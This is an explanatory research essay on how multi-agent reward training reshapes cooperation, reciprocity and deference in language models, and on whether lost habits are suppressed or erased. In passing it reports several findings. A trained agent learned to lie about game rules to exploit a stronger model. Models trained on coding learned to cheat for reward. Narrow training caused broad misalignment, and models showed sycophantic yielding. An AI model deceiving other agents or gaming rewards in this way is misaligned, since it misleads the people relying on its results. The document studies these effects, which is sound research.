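# Telling suppressed social dispositions from overwritten ones in language models trained with multi-agent rewards

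## The social habits language models bring to games, and how reward training works

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers increasingly run several together as agents that negotiate, divide up work, check each other's answers and draw on shared resources. The models bring social habits to these tasks. Some come from the human writing they learned to predict, and some from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For instance, many models start a game by cooperating, and many drop a correct answer when others disagree. A disposition is a stable tendency of this kind that appears across a range of situations.

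Multi-agent reward training can change these dispositions. Models play games with each other and earn scores, and the training adjusts each model to make high-scoring play more common. A model that used to cooperate may then stop. Researchers cannot tell from its play whether the internal machinery behind the old habit is gone or only inactive, and inactive machinery can start working again when the wording, the opponent or the training changes. Tests to distinguish the two cases need a record of how the model behaved before the games began.

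### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard game for studying cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each player's points depend on both choices. In each cell, the first number is player A's points.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So in a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, and two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

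When the game is repeated, defecting now can lose A points later. Suppose the game ends after each round with probability w, and B follows "grim trigger", cooperating until the first defection and defecting ever after. The game lasts 1/w rounds on average, so steady cooperation earns A an average of 3/w points. Defecting from the start earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, for an average of 5 + (1 − w)/w. Cooperation does at least as well whenever w is one half or less. If w is 0.1, cooperating earns an average of 30 points and defecting earns 14.

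This argument is weaker when both players know which round is last, because a defection in that round can't be punished later. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told five models that they would play exactly ten rounds. Four cooperated in every round of every game, and GPT-5 defected only in the tenth. Cooperating in the tenth round earns fewer points than defecting, whatever the other player does, so the four models' cooperation there is fairly good evidence of habit rather than a calculation about points.

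### Reciprocity and deference

Reciprocity means cooperating more after a partner cooperates than after a partner defects. For example, two agents might share a daily quota of web searches. On Monday agent A leaves half the quota for agent B, and on Tuesday B leaves half for A. If A had used it all on Monday, B would have used it all on Tuesday.

Deference means yielding to another agent's view or wishes because that agent holds them, not because of its reasons. Suppose agents A and B add up an invoice. A gets 412, and B reports 421 without showing any working. A defers if it switches to 421, but not if B points out a line that A skipped and A corrects its total.

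Pal and colleagues measured reciprocity directly. They named the two actions L and R to avoid the game's loaded vocabulary. For each possible outcome of the previous round, they asked each model 50 times what it would do next. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated after mutual cooperation. When the model had cooperated and its partner had defected, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o never cooperated in the next round, while Llama cooperated 13 times in 50. The models differed more after mutual defection, when Claude always returned to cooperation and GPT-4o never did.

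Such habits can differ between two models from the same developer. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2 and Llama 3 play 100-round games against opponents that defected at random. Llama 2 cooperated more than people usually do and forgave opponents that defected less than 30% of the time, while Llama 3 exploited any opponent that did not always cooperate.

### How training builds a model and changes it

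*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which language models are usually trained. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, producing a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on chosen examples of prompts with good responses. Preference training comes next and uses pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one.

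The base model has already learned a good deal of human social behaviour. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) had models predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. In the multi-round games, base models beat their assistant-trained counterparts at prediction by 9.7 to 1. A model that predicts retaliation and forgiveness well has learned something about both, though this doesn't mean it will retaliate or forgive when it plays.

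Reinforcement learning works without example answers. The model makes attempts, a rule scores each one, and the training changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. One common method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It samples a group of attempts at the same prompt and scores each against the group's average, usually dividing by the spread:

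advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

In four attempts at the one-round prisoner's dilemma against a partner that cooperates, a model might cooperate twice, earning 3 each time, and defect twice, earning 5 each time. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 1, so defecting gets an advantage of +1 and cooperating gets −1. Against a partner that defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages. Either way, the update pushes the model towards greedy play, which maximizes its own short-run reward and leaves the group worse off. If the model cooperates in all four attempts against the same partner, every reward is the same and every advantage is zero, so these attempts don't change its habit, and the method can only reinforce defection that the model sometimes tries.

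Researchers often save memory by training low-rank adapters instead of the whole model. They freeze the original weights and learn small additions to them, so a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, they train about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but the old habit may not survive inside the trained model, because that model computes with the sum, and BA can cancel what W used to do.

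Several of the tests use measurements taken inside the model while it runs. At each position in the text, the model holds a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. The values at any point are the model's activations. A direction in this space can correspond to a property of the text or of the coming answer. For example, Yang and colleagues looked for a direction for sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them) by comparing activations on 450 prompts when the answer agreed with the user and when it did not. Adding the direction to the activations made each of three models more sycophantic, and subtracting it made them less so.

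### Cooperation changes before any game training

*CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a strong reason not to treat the base model as the natural state and attribute everything lost since then to reward training in games. The study covers three checkpoints, or saved versions, from each of seven model lineages: the base model, the supervised checkpoint, and an "aligned" checkpoint that had also gone through preference or reward training. These are ordinary public releases that had no multi-agent reward training.

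Copies of each of the 21 checkpoints played one another for 200 rounds in seven social dilemmas, seeing either the last two rounds or the last forty. The table gives average cooperation when they saw the last forty, under the payoffs that most favour cooperation in each game.

| Game and cooperative choice | Base | Supervised | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: pay into a shared pool | 59.8% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
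| Common resource: take less | 68.0% | 31.4% | 23.6% |
| Donation: pay to benefit the others | 54.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Volunteer: bear a cost that benefits all | 80.6% | 51.9% | 46.0% |
| Assurance: join a project that needs enough members | 87.2% | 80.8% | 85.2% |

A longer memory also reduced cooperation more in later checkpoints. Averaged over the six games with two choices, going from two visible rounds to forty lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 in supervised checkpoints and 10.9 in aligned ones. Most of the extra drop is already present after supervised fine-tuning. The further 2.8 points at the aligned stage are small compared with the differences between lineages, and their confidence interval includes zero.

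Testing only single decisions would have missed some of this. In one-shot public-goods games, the aligned checkpoints contributed 8.6 points more than the supervised ones, but that lead disappeared in repeated play. Part of the difference could have come from the partners, since each checkpoint played only copies of itself. Liu and colleagues therefore also gave the supervised and aligned checkpoints identical records of past public-goods play. When the instructions said another round was likely, showing the records rather than hiding them lowered contributions by 16 points at the supervised stage and 22 at the aligned stage.

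The averages combine lineages that behave very differently. Long histories reduced InternLM2's cooperation more in the base model (by 7.6 points) than after either later stage. In the public-goods game, the aligned checkpoint of the Zephyr lineage contributed 84–91% of the time, against about 48% for its base. Three of the seven base models contributed 98–100% of the time at every payoff setting, even when the private cost of contributing tripled. A model that favored one answer regardless of the payoffs would produce the same rates, so a high cooperation rate in a base model is weak evidence of a disposition to cooperate, let alone to reciprocate.

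The word "inherited" is ambiguous until someone names the baseline. In the lineage from Llama 3.1 to Tülu 3, at the most favourable payoff setting of the public-goods game, the base model contributed 98% of the time, the supervised checkpoint 51% and the aligned checkpoint 45%. Suppose a developer starts reward training in games from the aligned checkpoint and contributions fall to zero. A test that brings them back to 45% has recovered everything that this training took away. Returning to 98% would also mean reversing a change that assistant training had already made. Either target is reasonable, but the tester has to state which one applies. The right baseline for judging what multi-agent reward training did is the starting checkpoint, the saved model from which that training begins. An inherited disposition is one that the model already had at that point.

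### How far models yield to each other

Deference needs the same care, and measurements of it before reward training vary widely. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, asked four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions, showed them the answers of six simulated peers, and asked again. The peers gave no reasons, so the test comes close to measuring pure deference. Models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers when three of the six peers were right, and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. The second rate ranged from 18.4% for Gemma 2 to 95.5% for Qwen2.5. Some of this is instability, since models changed a quarter of their answers even when all six peers said they were unsure.

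Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found much lower rates of conformity. When seven peers all gave the same wrong answer, twelve open models adopted it 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 17.4% when labels identified the peers as fellow AI assistants and fell to 6.7% when the models reasoned before answering. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models also conform, but mostly towards answers close to their own and hardly at all towards distant ones.

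The models, tasks and scoring differ between the study that found 63% and the one that found 13%, but the timing of the pressure probably matters a lot. Soffer's models saw the peers' answers along with the question, while Qu's had already committed to an answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared these two situations using claims from users. When the sentence "I think the answer is X" named a wrong option before the question, assistant-trained models switched to it on 12–52% of the items they otherwise got right. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they switched on 61–100%.

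The two kinds of yielding also arise at different stages of training. Every base model in that study already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and more to a professor's than to an unreliable stranger's. Base models rarely dropped an answer when someone objected without giving a reason or an alternative. That behavior appeared with assistant training. The same training also made models hold their answers more firmly, which may be why *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found instruction-tuned models less likely to follow a majority. A firmer model changes fewer answers even if it gives the other party's view as much weight as before.

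A baseline that matches only a model's average behavior is not enough. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages and found that models usually start yielding to users before assistant training, but the questions on which they yield most take shape during it. For Tülu 3 8B, the model's own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting those questions, compared with 19% for a sibling trained from the same base by another route. The study measured deference to users, so its findings may not apply to deference between agents. If they do, a related model is a poor substitute for the actual starting checkpoint.

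Agents in live debates exchange reasons as well as answers, so an agent may yield out of deference, persuasion or both. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran debates among ten copies of the same small model. Depending on the model and task, agents adopted the previous round's most common answer 26.5–85.5% of the time and abandoned correct answers 6.9–70.0% of the time. A control in which each agent revised its work alone helps isolate the social effect. On hard arithmetic, copies of Llama 3.1 reached 67.6% agreement after debating and 46.5% in the control. For Ministral 3, debate lowered agreement on the same task from 55.2% to 42.3%, so its 70% rate of abandoning correct answers looks more like confusion than deference.

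Larger models have similar trouble. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied debates without a judge among models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, and counted those that began in disagreement with at least one agent right. With two agents, 55–86% of them failed to end in agreement on the right answer, and with three agents 27–52% did. (These figures include debates that ended still in disagreement, so they overstate yielding.)

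Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, told agents in the prompt what the payoff was for each correct answer and instructed them to maximise the total. The agents still switched from right to wrong answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. However, reward training changes a model's weights, which a payoff described in a prompt does not.

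## What multi-agent reward training does to cooperation, reciprocity and deference

Rewarding models for their own points in games where a player can gain by being selfish tends to make them stop cooperating. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three two-player games, and all the models ended up playing greedily. Changing the training rule kept most runs of one Qwen model cooperative. Evidence is mixed on whether selfish play spreads beyond the games, and there is little on deference.

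### Three games where selfishness pays

One of the games was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with ten rounds and the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt didn't name the game and called the two actions A and B, to keep a model from relying on what it had read about "cooperating" and "defecting", though it could still have recognised the payoffs.

In Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points apiece to each agent, both agents see all the values, and at least one kind is worth more to one agent than to the other. Both then state at the same time how many of each they want. The game applies this rule to each kind of item:

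items received = items available × own request / (the larger of the items available and the two requests combined)

Suppose agents A and B are dividing ten hats, each worth 10 points to A and 1 point to B. If A asks for all ten and B asks for none, A gets 100 points. If both ask for all ten, each gets five, so B gains 5 points and A loses 50. Over many rounds, each agent is equally often the one who values an item more, so both do better if each leaves the other the items the other values more.

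In Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins. Each agent privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other, so neither can tell the coins' value from its own hand alone. Each agent sends one message before requesting coins, and the game reveals the hands and requests before the next round. Honest agents that always leave the coins to the agent with the winning hand average 50 points each per round, compared with 27.5 for agents that always request all ten coins.

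### Naive training makes models greedy

Piche and colleagues began with naive multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains each agent on its own reward as if the other agents were a fixed part of the environment. Each model played against itself, and training updated only a low-rank adapter. They used a version of GRPO for whole games, in which the model played several complete games from the same random starting conditions and the algorithm compared an agent's reward from a given round onwards with the average in the other games.

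In every game and every model family, the average reward settled at the level that two greedy agents earn (1 point a round in the prisoner's dilemma, 82.5 in Split No-Comm and 27.5 in Trust-and-Split). In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models started above that level and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before their rewards collapsed, while Llama and Gemma started low and went straight to greedy play. The prisoner's dilemma is the best evidence that training removed a habit the models already had, since Llama and Gemma had little cooperation to lose in the other two games.

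Training didn't remove every decent habit. In Split No-Comm, the agents learned to request the maximum of every item, including items they valued less than their partner did. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully and then requested all the coins. The honesty probably survived because lying doesn't increase an agent's reward when its partner will request everything regardless of the message.

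Although it is called "naive", this kind of training does take account of retaliation within a game, because each action gets credit for the rewards in later rounds. But only strong retaliation makes defection unprofitable. Suppose B is cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, and A defects, earning 5 points instead of 3. Suppose this lowers the chance that B cooperates in the next round by r, and A then goes back to cooperating. A's expected loss in that round is 3r points, or 2.7r after the discount of 0.9 a round that Piche and colleagues used. Looking one round ahead, defecting lowers A's total reward only if r is above 74 percentage points. Longer retaliation lowers that threshold. In self-play, however, B is the same model as A, so updates that make A defect regardless of its partner's last move also make B retaliate less selectively. This lowers r, which makes defecting more profitable.

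Naive training does not account for the partner's learning. If A defects today, B's next update may make B defect more often tomorrow, but A's update does not reflect that harm. Reasoning backwards from a known last round is a less likely cause of the collapse, since Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained on games of random length.

A second group got the same result with a different model and algorithm. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of separate learners, both starting from Google's small gemma-2-2b-it, on 20-round prisoner's dilemmas. They used proximal policy optimisation, which learns to estimate future rewards instead of comparing a group of attempts. Across five runs with different random seeds, the learners settled into mutual defection, with an average payoff of 1. Small networks trained from scratch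 had behaved this way since the 1990s. The newer experiments show that a model's habits from human text and assistant training don't prevent it.

The greed comes from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. When Piche and colleagues rewarded each agent in Trust-and-Split for the sum of both agents' points, the agents averaged 49.9 of the possible 50, but greedy agents could exploit them badly.

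### Exploiting a stronger model

Piche and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight OpenAI model run at low reasoning effort. The Qwen agent did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to earn more than GPT-OSS in Trust-and-Split, and the gap kept widening.

One of the agent's tactics was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and GPT-OSS should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS went along with this. Its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not whether its opponent was lying, so more reasoning might have protected it. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low effort, showed the same pattern after about 150 steps.

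In self-play, Qwen stayed honest while becoming greedy. Its honesty lasted only as long as lying brought no benefit, which is a reason to be careful about calling a habit robust just because it survived one round of training.

### How Advantage Alignment teaches reciprocity

To get cooperation without such gullibility, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that three of them had helped to develop for small networks. It keeps the naive update and adds a term to it. When agent A acts in round t, its action receives this credit:

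credit = A's advantage in round t + β × γ × (B's advantage in round t) × S

An agent's advantage in a round is how much more it earns from that round onwards than the average in comparable games. S adds up A's advantages in earlier rounds, multiplying each by the discount γ once for every round that has passed since. Because γ is slightly below 1, recent rounds count for more. The coefficient β sets the strength of the extra term, and when β is zero the rule is the same as naive training.

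The extra term is positive when S and B's advantage have the same sign, which produces four cases.

| | A's action helps B | A's action hurts B |
|---|---|---|
| **A has recently done well** | more credit | less credit |
| **A has recently done badly** | less credit | more credit |

Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the values used for the prisoner's dilemma. B defects in round 1, and A's advantage in that round is −2. In round 2, S is 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8. If A then defects, giving B an advantage of −2, the extra term adds 0.5 × 0.9 × (−2) × (−1.8) = 1.62 to the credit for defecting. If A instead cooperates, giving B an advantage of +2, the term subtracts 1.62 from the credit for cooperating, so training reinforces punishing B's earlier defection.

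The discount makes forgiveness possible. If A's advantage in round 2 is +2, then in round 3 S is 0.81 × (−2) + 0.9 × 2, or +0.18. The recent good round slightly outweighs the older bad one, so the extra term now favours helping B. In one sample game from Piche and colleagues, the trained agent defects in round 3 after its partner has defected, then cooperates again in rounds 4 and 5 once the partner does.

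The derivation assumes that B tends to choose whatever earns it more reward. If A helps B only when A has been doing well, treating A well earns B more reward, so B will tend to learn to do it. A needs access to B's advantages only during training, and in actual play it has the same information as any other player.

Piche and colleagues tested the parts of the method by removing them one at a time, with three seeds for each version. The table gives average reward per round in self-play.

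| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without past opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without matched games as the baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the extra term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Two greedy agents | 1.0 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

Without the extra term, the agents became greedy in all three games with every seed. The other two parts of the method each matter in one game. The full method uses an earlier version of the agent as the opponent in half of the games played, and training on Split No-Comm collapses without this. Comparing games played with the same random hands reduces the noise in Trust-and-Split enough for the agents to learn.

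The method is not yet reliable. In the larger runs with eight seeds, two seeds ended at the greedy level in Split No-Comm, two did so in Trust-and-Split, and one became unstable in the prisoner's dilemma. All the successes come from Qwen 2.5. When Piche and colleagues tried Olmo 3 7B with the same settings, all three seeds broke down and produced malformed text. If β is too large, agents can also raise the extra term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

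Taking account of an opponent's learning doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a "shaper" on its total reward over several games, while its opponent updated after each game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper learned to steer its opponent into an exploitable position. But in games where both sides gain from coordinating, shaping raised the joint payoff.

Advantage Alignment may have taught Qwen a new version of reciprocity, as it can with small networks that have never read any human text, rather than protecting the reciprocity Qwen already had. The untrained Qwen model played something like tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma when a prompt told it to, but similar prompts didn't produce robust cooperation in the splitting games, so the trained agents' behaviour in those games is at least partly new.

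### How far the change spreads

A model that learns to defect in one game may have learned a rule for that game or become more selfish in general. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans found evidence for the second. They rewarded a model for its payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. It also became consistently more selfish and individualistic on three measures from outside the game. In the first, the Dictator Game, one player decides how to divide a sum with another who has no say. The second, Social Value Orientation, measures how much weight someone gives to another person's payoff when choosing between possible splits. The third, the Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire, measures how far people agree with statements about their own greatness and about their rivals.

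Two of these measures, the Dictator Game and Social Value Orientation, closely resemble the training task. A model that has learned to pick whichever option gives it the most points will keep more in the first and look more individualistic on the second, even without a wider change in character. The questionnaire results are harder to explain this way because the questionnaire offers no points to maximise, though a model could still be describing how it has learned to play.

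Supervised training on a narrow task can have wide effects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, analysed models that had learned to write insecure code from examples and then misbehaved in areas unrelated to code. Reward training instead reinforces things the model already does some of the time, and its wider effects have been less consistent.

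In one experiment, researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on many coding tasks where cheating could earn the reward. Both models learned to cheat, and they also cheated on some unfamiliar tasks. But the training made almost no difference on tests for sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar misconduct. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them on supervised examples, so they were not immune. The reward training may not have had this effect because almost all of it was on software tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a similar experiment with three fixed ways to cheat. The cheating was consistent in that experiment, but wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and runs.

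Other experiments suggest that the effects of reward training spread mainly to tasks that resemble the trained one. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports on a 4-billion-parameter model that learned six kinds of negotiation and coordination, including haggling over a price, dividing several goods and scheduling a meeting. Training on one task helped most with tasks of similar structure, although one broad task, in which the agents bargained over several issues at once, improved performance on nearly all the others. *Emergent Deceptive Behaviors in Reward-Optimizing LLMs* likewise describes the exploits that models learned in five games with loopholes as transferable skills. Such skills are narrower than a general preference for oneself over others.

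Rewards for winning don't automatically produce broad social ability. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models on games such as Werewolf and Avalon, where players work out who is secretly on which side. Rewarding only wins gave erratic results. In Werewolf, the average reward reached about 0.88 and then fell to 0.38. When they instead rewarded a Qwen model for correctly naming each player's side in Avalon, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%.

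Training can have wide effects when the reward covers general traits. In 2026 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning towards beneficial traits improved results on dozens of benchmarks outside the training domains. This is weaker evidence about the effects of training on narrow games, because a reward for beneficial traits already covers behaviour that matters in many settings.

Training in the prisoner's dilemma probably makes a model greedier in other decisions about how to divide payoffs. It is much less clear whether the training changes behavior that has little to do with payoffs. A model that always defects in the trained game may still share or reciprocate elsewhere, so defection in that game alone is poor evidence that the model has lost the habit of cooperating.

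### Reward training and deference

There is less evidence on deference, and the effect depends on whether the reward favours holding firm, as it often does in negotiation. Before training, the model in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* gave way at the first sign of resistance. When it played the buyer, only 3% of its opening offers were below its target price, so it usually had no room to bargain. After training, 78% were below the target. This looks like a fall in deference to the other side's wishes, though part of the change may come from the model learning how haggling works.

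Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, studied deference to other agents' answers. They recorded a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked again after showing it the answers of simulated peers. The model also saw an invented history of how often each peer had agreed with it. They trained five Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO and a reward for the correct final answer.

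Robustness here means the relative change in accuracy when peers are present. In the most accurate set-up, models averaged 65.6% alone and 60.7% with peers, a relative fall of about 7%. When the training examples included peers, robustness worsened by about 4% in the smallest models and improved by about 4% in the larger ones. It generally worsened when the examples left peers out. The detailed results are more mixed than the paper's abstract, which emphasizes the loss of robustness.

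Robustness is also an indirect measure of deference, because a model's accuracy with peers depends on both the mistakes peers correct and the ones they cause. The share of originally correct answers that a model keeps is a more direct measure. On average, reward training left this share within one percentage point of the starting model's, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered it by about 16 points. When peers backed the most plausible wrong option, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model kept 54.0% of its correct answers before reward training and 57.7% after.

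These small changes are not very surprising, because the peers were sometimes right and following them then earned the reward. A reward for correct answers favors deferring more selectively over not deferring at all. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in a game where yielding always loses points.

Researchers also disagree about where deference between agents comes from. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute it largely to preference training, which they argue penalises dissent. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) compared base models with their assistant-trained versions when peers argued for a wrong answer. The base models gave way at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons, though some of this was persuasion rather than deference, because the peers gave arguments. On either account, the starting checkpoint already has the tendency to defer, and multi-agent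 training could remove it.

### Why greedy play doesn't settle what happened to the old habit

Reward training can reverse a selfish strategy as well as create one. In an earlier experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, researchers trained a model to play selfishly, then trained the selfish strategy out with moral rewards, some based on the action itself and others on its consequences for both players. They used "unlearning" to mean that the model had re-prioritised its strategies, and did not claim to have deleted the selfish one. A model that stops cooperating may likewise still have its cooperative strategy but give priority to another.

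Average rewards in self-play can't show that a model has stopped reciprocating. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that always defect each earn 1 point per round, and so do two agents that defect first and then copy each other's last move, because neither ever sees a cooperative move to return. The two kinds of agent behave differently only when a partner cooperates. In Trust-and-Split, greedy agents did take advantage of cooperative partners, so at least there they had stopped returning cooperation.

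A model that defects against everyone could have come to do so in different ways. The trained adapter might cancel the computation that turns a partner's cooperation into cooperation in return. Or it might leave that computation running and add a stronger push towards defection. In that case, anything that weakened the push could bring reciprocity back.

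## What it means for a disposition to be suppressed, re-scoped or overwritten

A disposition consists of a pattern of behaviour, which is how likely the model is to make each choice in a given situation, and the internal computation that produces that pattern. Reward training can change the pattern while leaving most of the computation in place, so a tester has to describe the two separately.

For reciprocity, the pattern comes down to a difference between two probabilities. Call everything about a situation except the partner's last move its context, including the wording, the payoffs, the persona and the kind of opponent. Then in any context:

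reciprocity gap = P(cooperate after the partner cooperates) − P(cooperate after the partner defects)

In Pal and colleagues' tests, this gap was 100 percentage points for GPT-4o and 74 for Llama 3.3 when the model itself had just cooperated.

Reciprocity is suppressed if the gap has closed in the contexts where the starting checkpoint had one, but the machinery behind it remains and can act again. It is re-scoped if the machinery remains and the gap has closed in some of those contexts but not others. It is overwritten if the gap has closed because the machinery is gone, so that regaining the behaviour takes about as much training as first learning it.

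### Two models that play alike

A toy model illustrates the difference. The input x is 1 if the partner has just cooperated and 0 if it has just defected. The model computes a score, g × x + b, and cooperates with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The gain g sets how strongly the partner's move affects the choice, and b is a general push towards or away from cooperating. The last column shows what happens when a researcher adds 4 to b in each trained model.

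| | g | b | Cooperates after cooperation / defection | The same, with 4 added to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 2 | −1 | 73% / 27% | not applied |
| Suppressed | 2 | −5 | 5% / 1% | 73% / 27% |
| Overwritten | 0 | −4 | 2% / 2% | 50% / 50% |

Both trained models nearly always defect, and 50 rounds of play would hardly distinguish them. Adding 4 to b makes both cooperate more, but only the suppressed model starts to reciprocate again. The overwritten model cooperates half the time with everybody. So a rise in cooperation shows that reciprocity has come back only if the model also cooperates more with cooperators than with defectors.

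Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, ran this experiment for real on a small network that compresses sixteen features into four numbers and reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature, B, then restored a single number, the bias on B's output. They scored detection by how often B's output was higher for an input containing B than for one without it, where 0.5 is chance. Restoring the bias raised the score from 0.505 to 0.815. A different edit, which took the absolute value of the hidden signal, also made the output larger, but mostly on inputs that lacked B, and the score was 0.159. The result shows how a tester could mistake a larger output for a recovered one, although this network is not a language model.

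The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a similar case, a fragile glass in protective packing. The glass wouldn't break if struck, but it keeps the molecular structure that makes glasses break. Philosophers call this kind of packing a mask, and suppression is masking in this sense, except that the packing is outside the glass, whereas reward training puts the block into the model's own weights. Philosophers disagree about whether something can have a disposition that its own inner properties always stop it from showing. Choi argues that it can't, and on that view a "suppressed disposition" is a lost disposition whose machinery survives. This disagreement makes little difference to testing, because both descriptions imply the same machinery and the same risk that it will act again.

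### Why the outcomes form a scale

In the toy model, re-scoping means that b is −5 in some contexts and −1 in others. As the share of contexts where b is −5 grows from a tenth to nine tenths to all of them, re-scoping turns into suppression with no sharp boundary. The gain, g, can also fall gradually. When g is 1 instead of 2, the gap is at most 24 points, whatever the value of b, compared with 46 at the start. The habit is then partly overwritten, and removing the block would restore about half of the original gap.

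Samanta and colleagues found such in-between states. With the network's first layer frozen, restoring the bias recovered most of the lost detection. In a version with a trainable middle layer, suppression lowered the score from 0.787 to 0.509. Restoring the bias raised it only to 0.538, and restoring B's output weights as well raised it to 0.688. When the first layer of the original network could also train at full speed, restoring the bias did not recover detection (0.501), although more flexible classifiers could still find traces of B.

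Language models can pass through these states in order. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained a model on English and French and then only on English. Renewed exposure to French soon after the model stopped writing it brought the language back at once, but relearning was markedly weaker after much longer training on English. They used supervised training, so the result may not carry over to training with rewards.

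Manley and Wasserman's philosophical account of dispositions also offers a way to grade the pattern. On their account, something is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which it is struck, and one glass is more fragile than another if it would break in more of them. It is hard to decide how to count and weigh the cases, and a tester has the same difficulty with contexts. The practical answer is to fix the list of contexts before training and run the same list on the starting checkpoint, because otherwise almost any result could be called "re-scoped".

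### When only the expectation has changed

An agent may stop cooperating because it has come to expect defection, although it would still return cooperation if it got any. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and returning a partner's cooperation is worth 3 extra points to it. If it believes that the partner will cooperate with probability p, then:

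value of cooperating = p × (3 + 3) = 6p

value of defecting = 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 4p + 1

It cooperates when p is above one half. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.3, it switches to defecting, although it values reciprocity as much as before. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) make the general point in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that assumptions about a partner can change the value of an action while preferences stay fixed. They add that cooperation can come from concern for the other player, from reciprocity as a means to an end, or from a wrong model of the opponent.

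The best-known example in language models is the "learned pessimism" reported in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025). Groups of four models played short prisoner's dilemmas, then a short public-goods game, then a ten-round public-goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote strategic lessons from the game logs. Groups that went through the whole sequence earned an average of 153.6 tokens in the last game, compared with 211.7 for groups that played only that game. In 62% of the reasoning traces from the full sequence, agents carried pessimism over from the earlier games. One agent decided to defect from the first round to avoid being the only cooperator.

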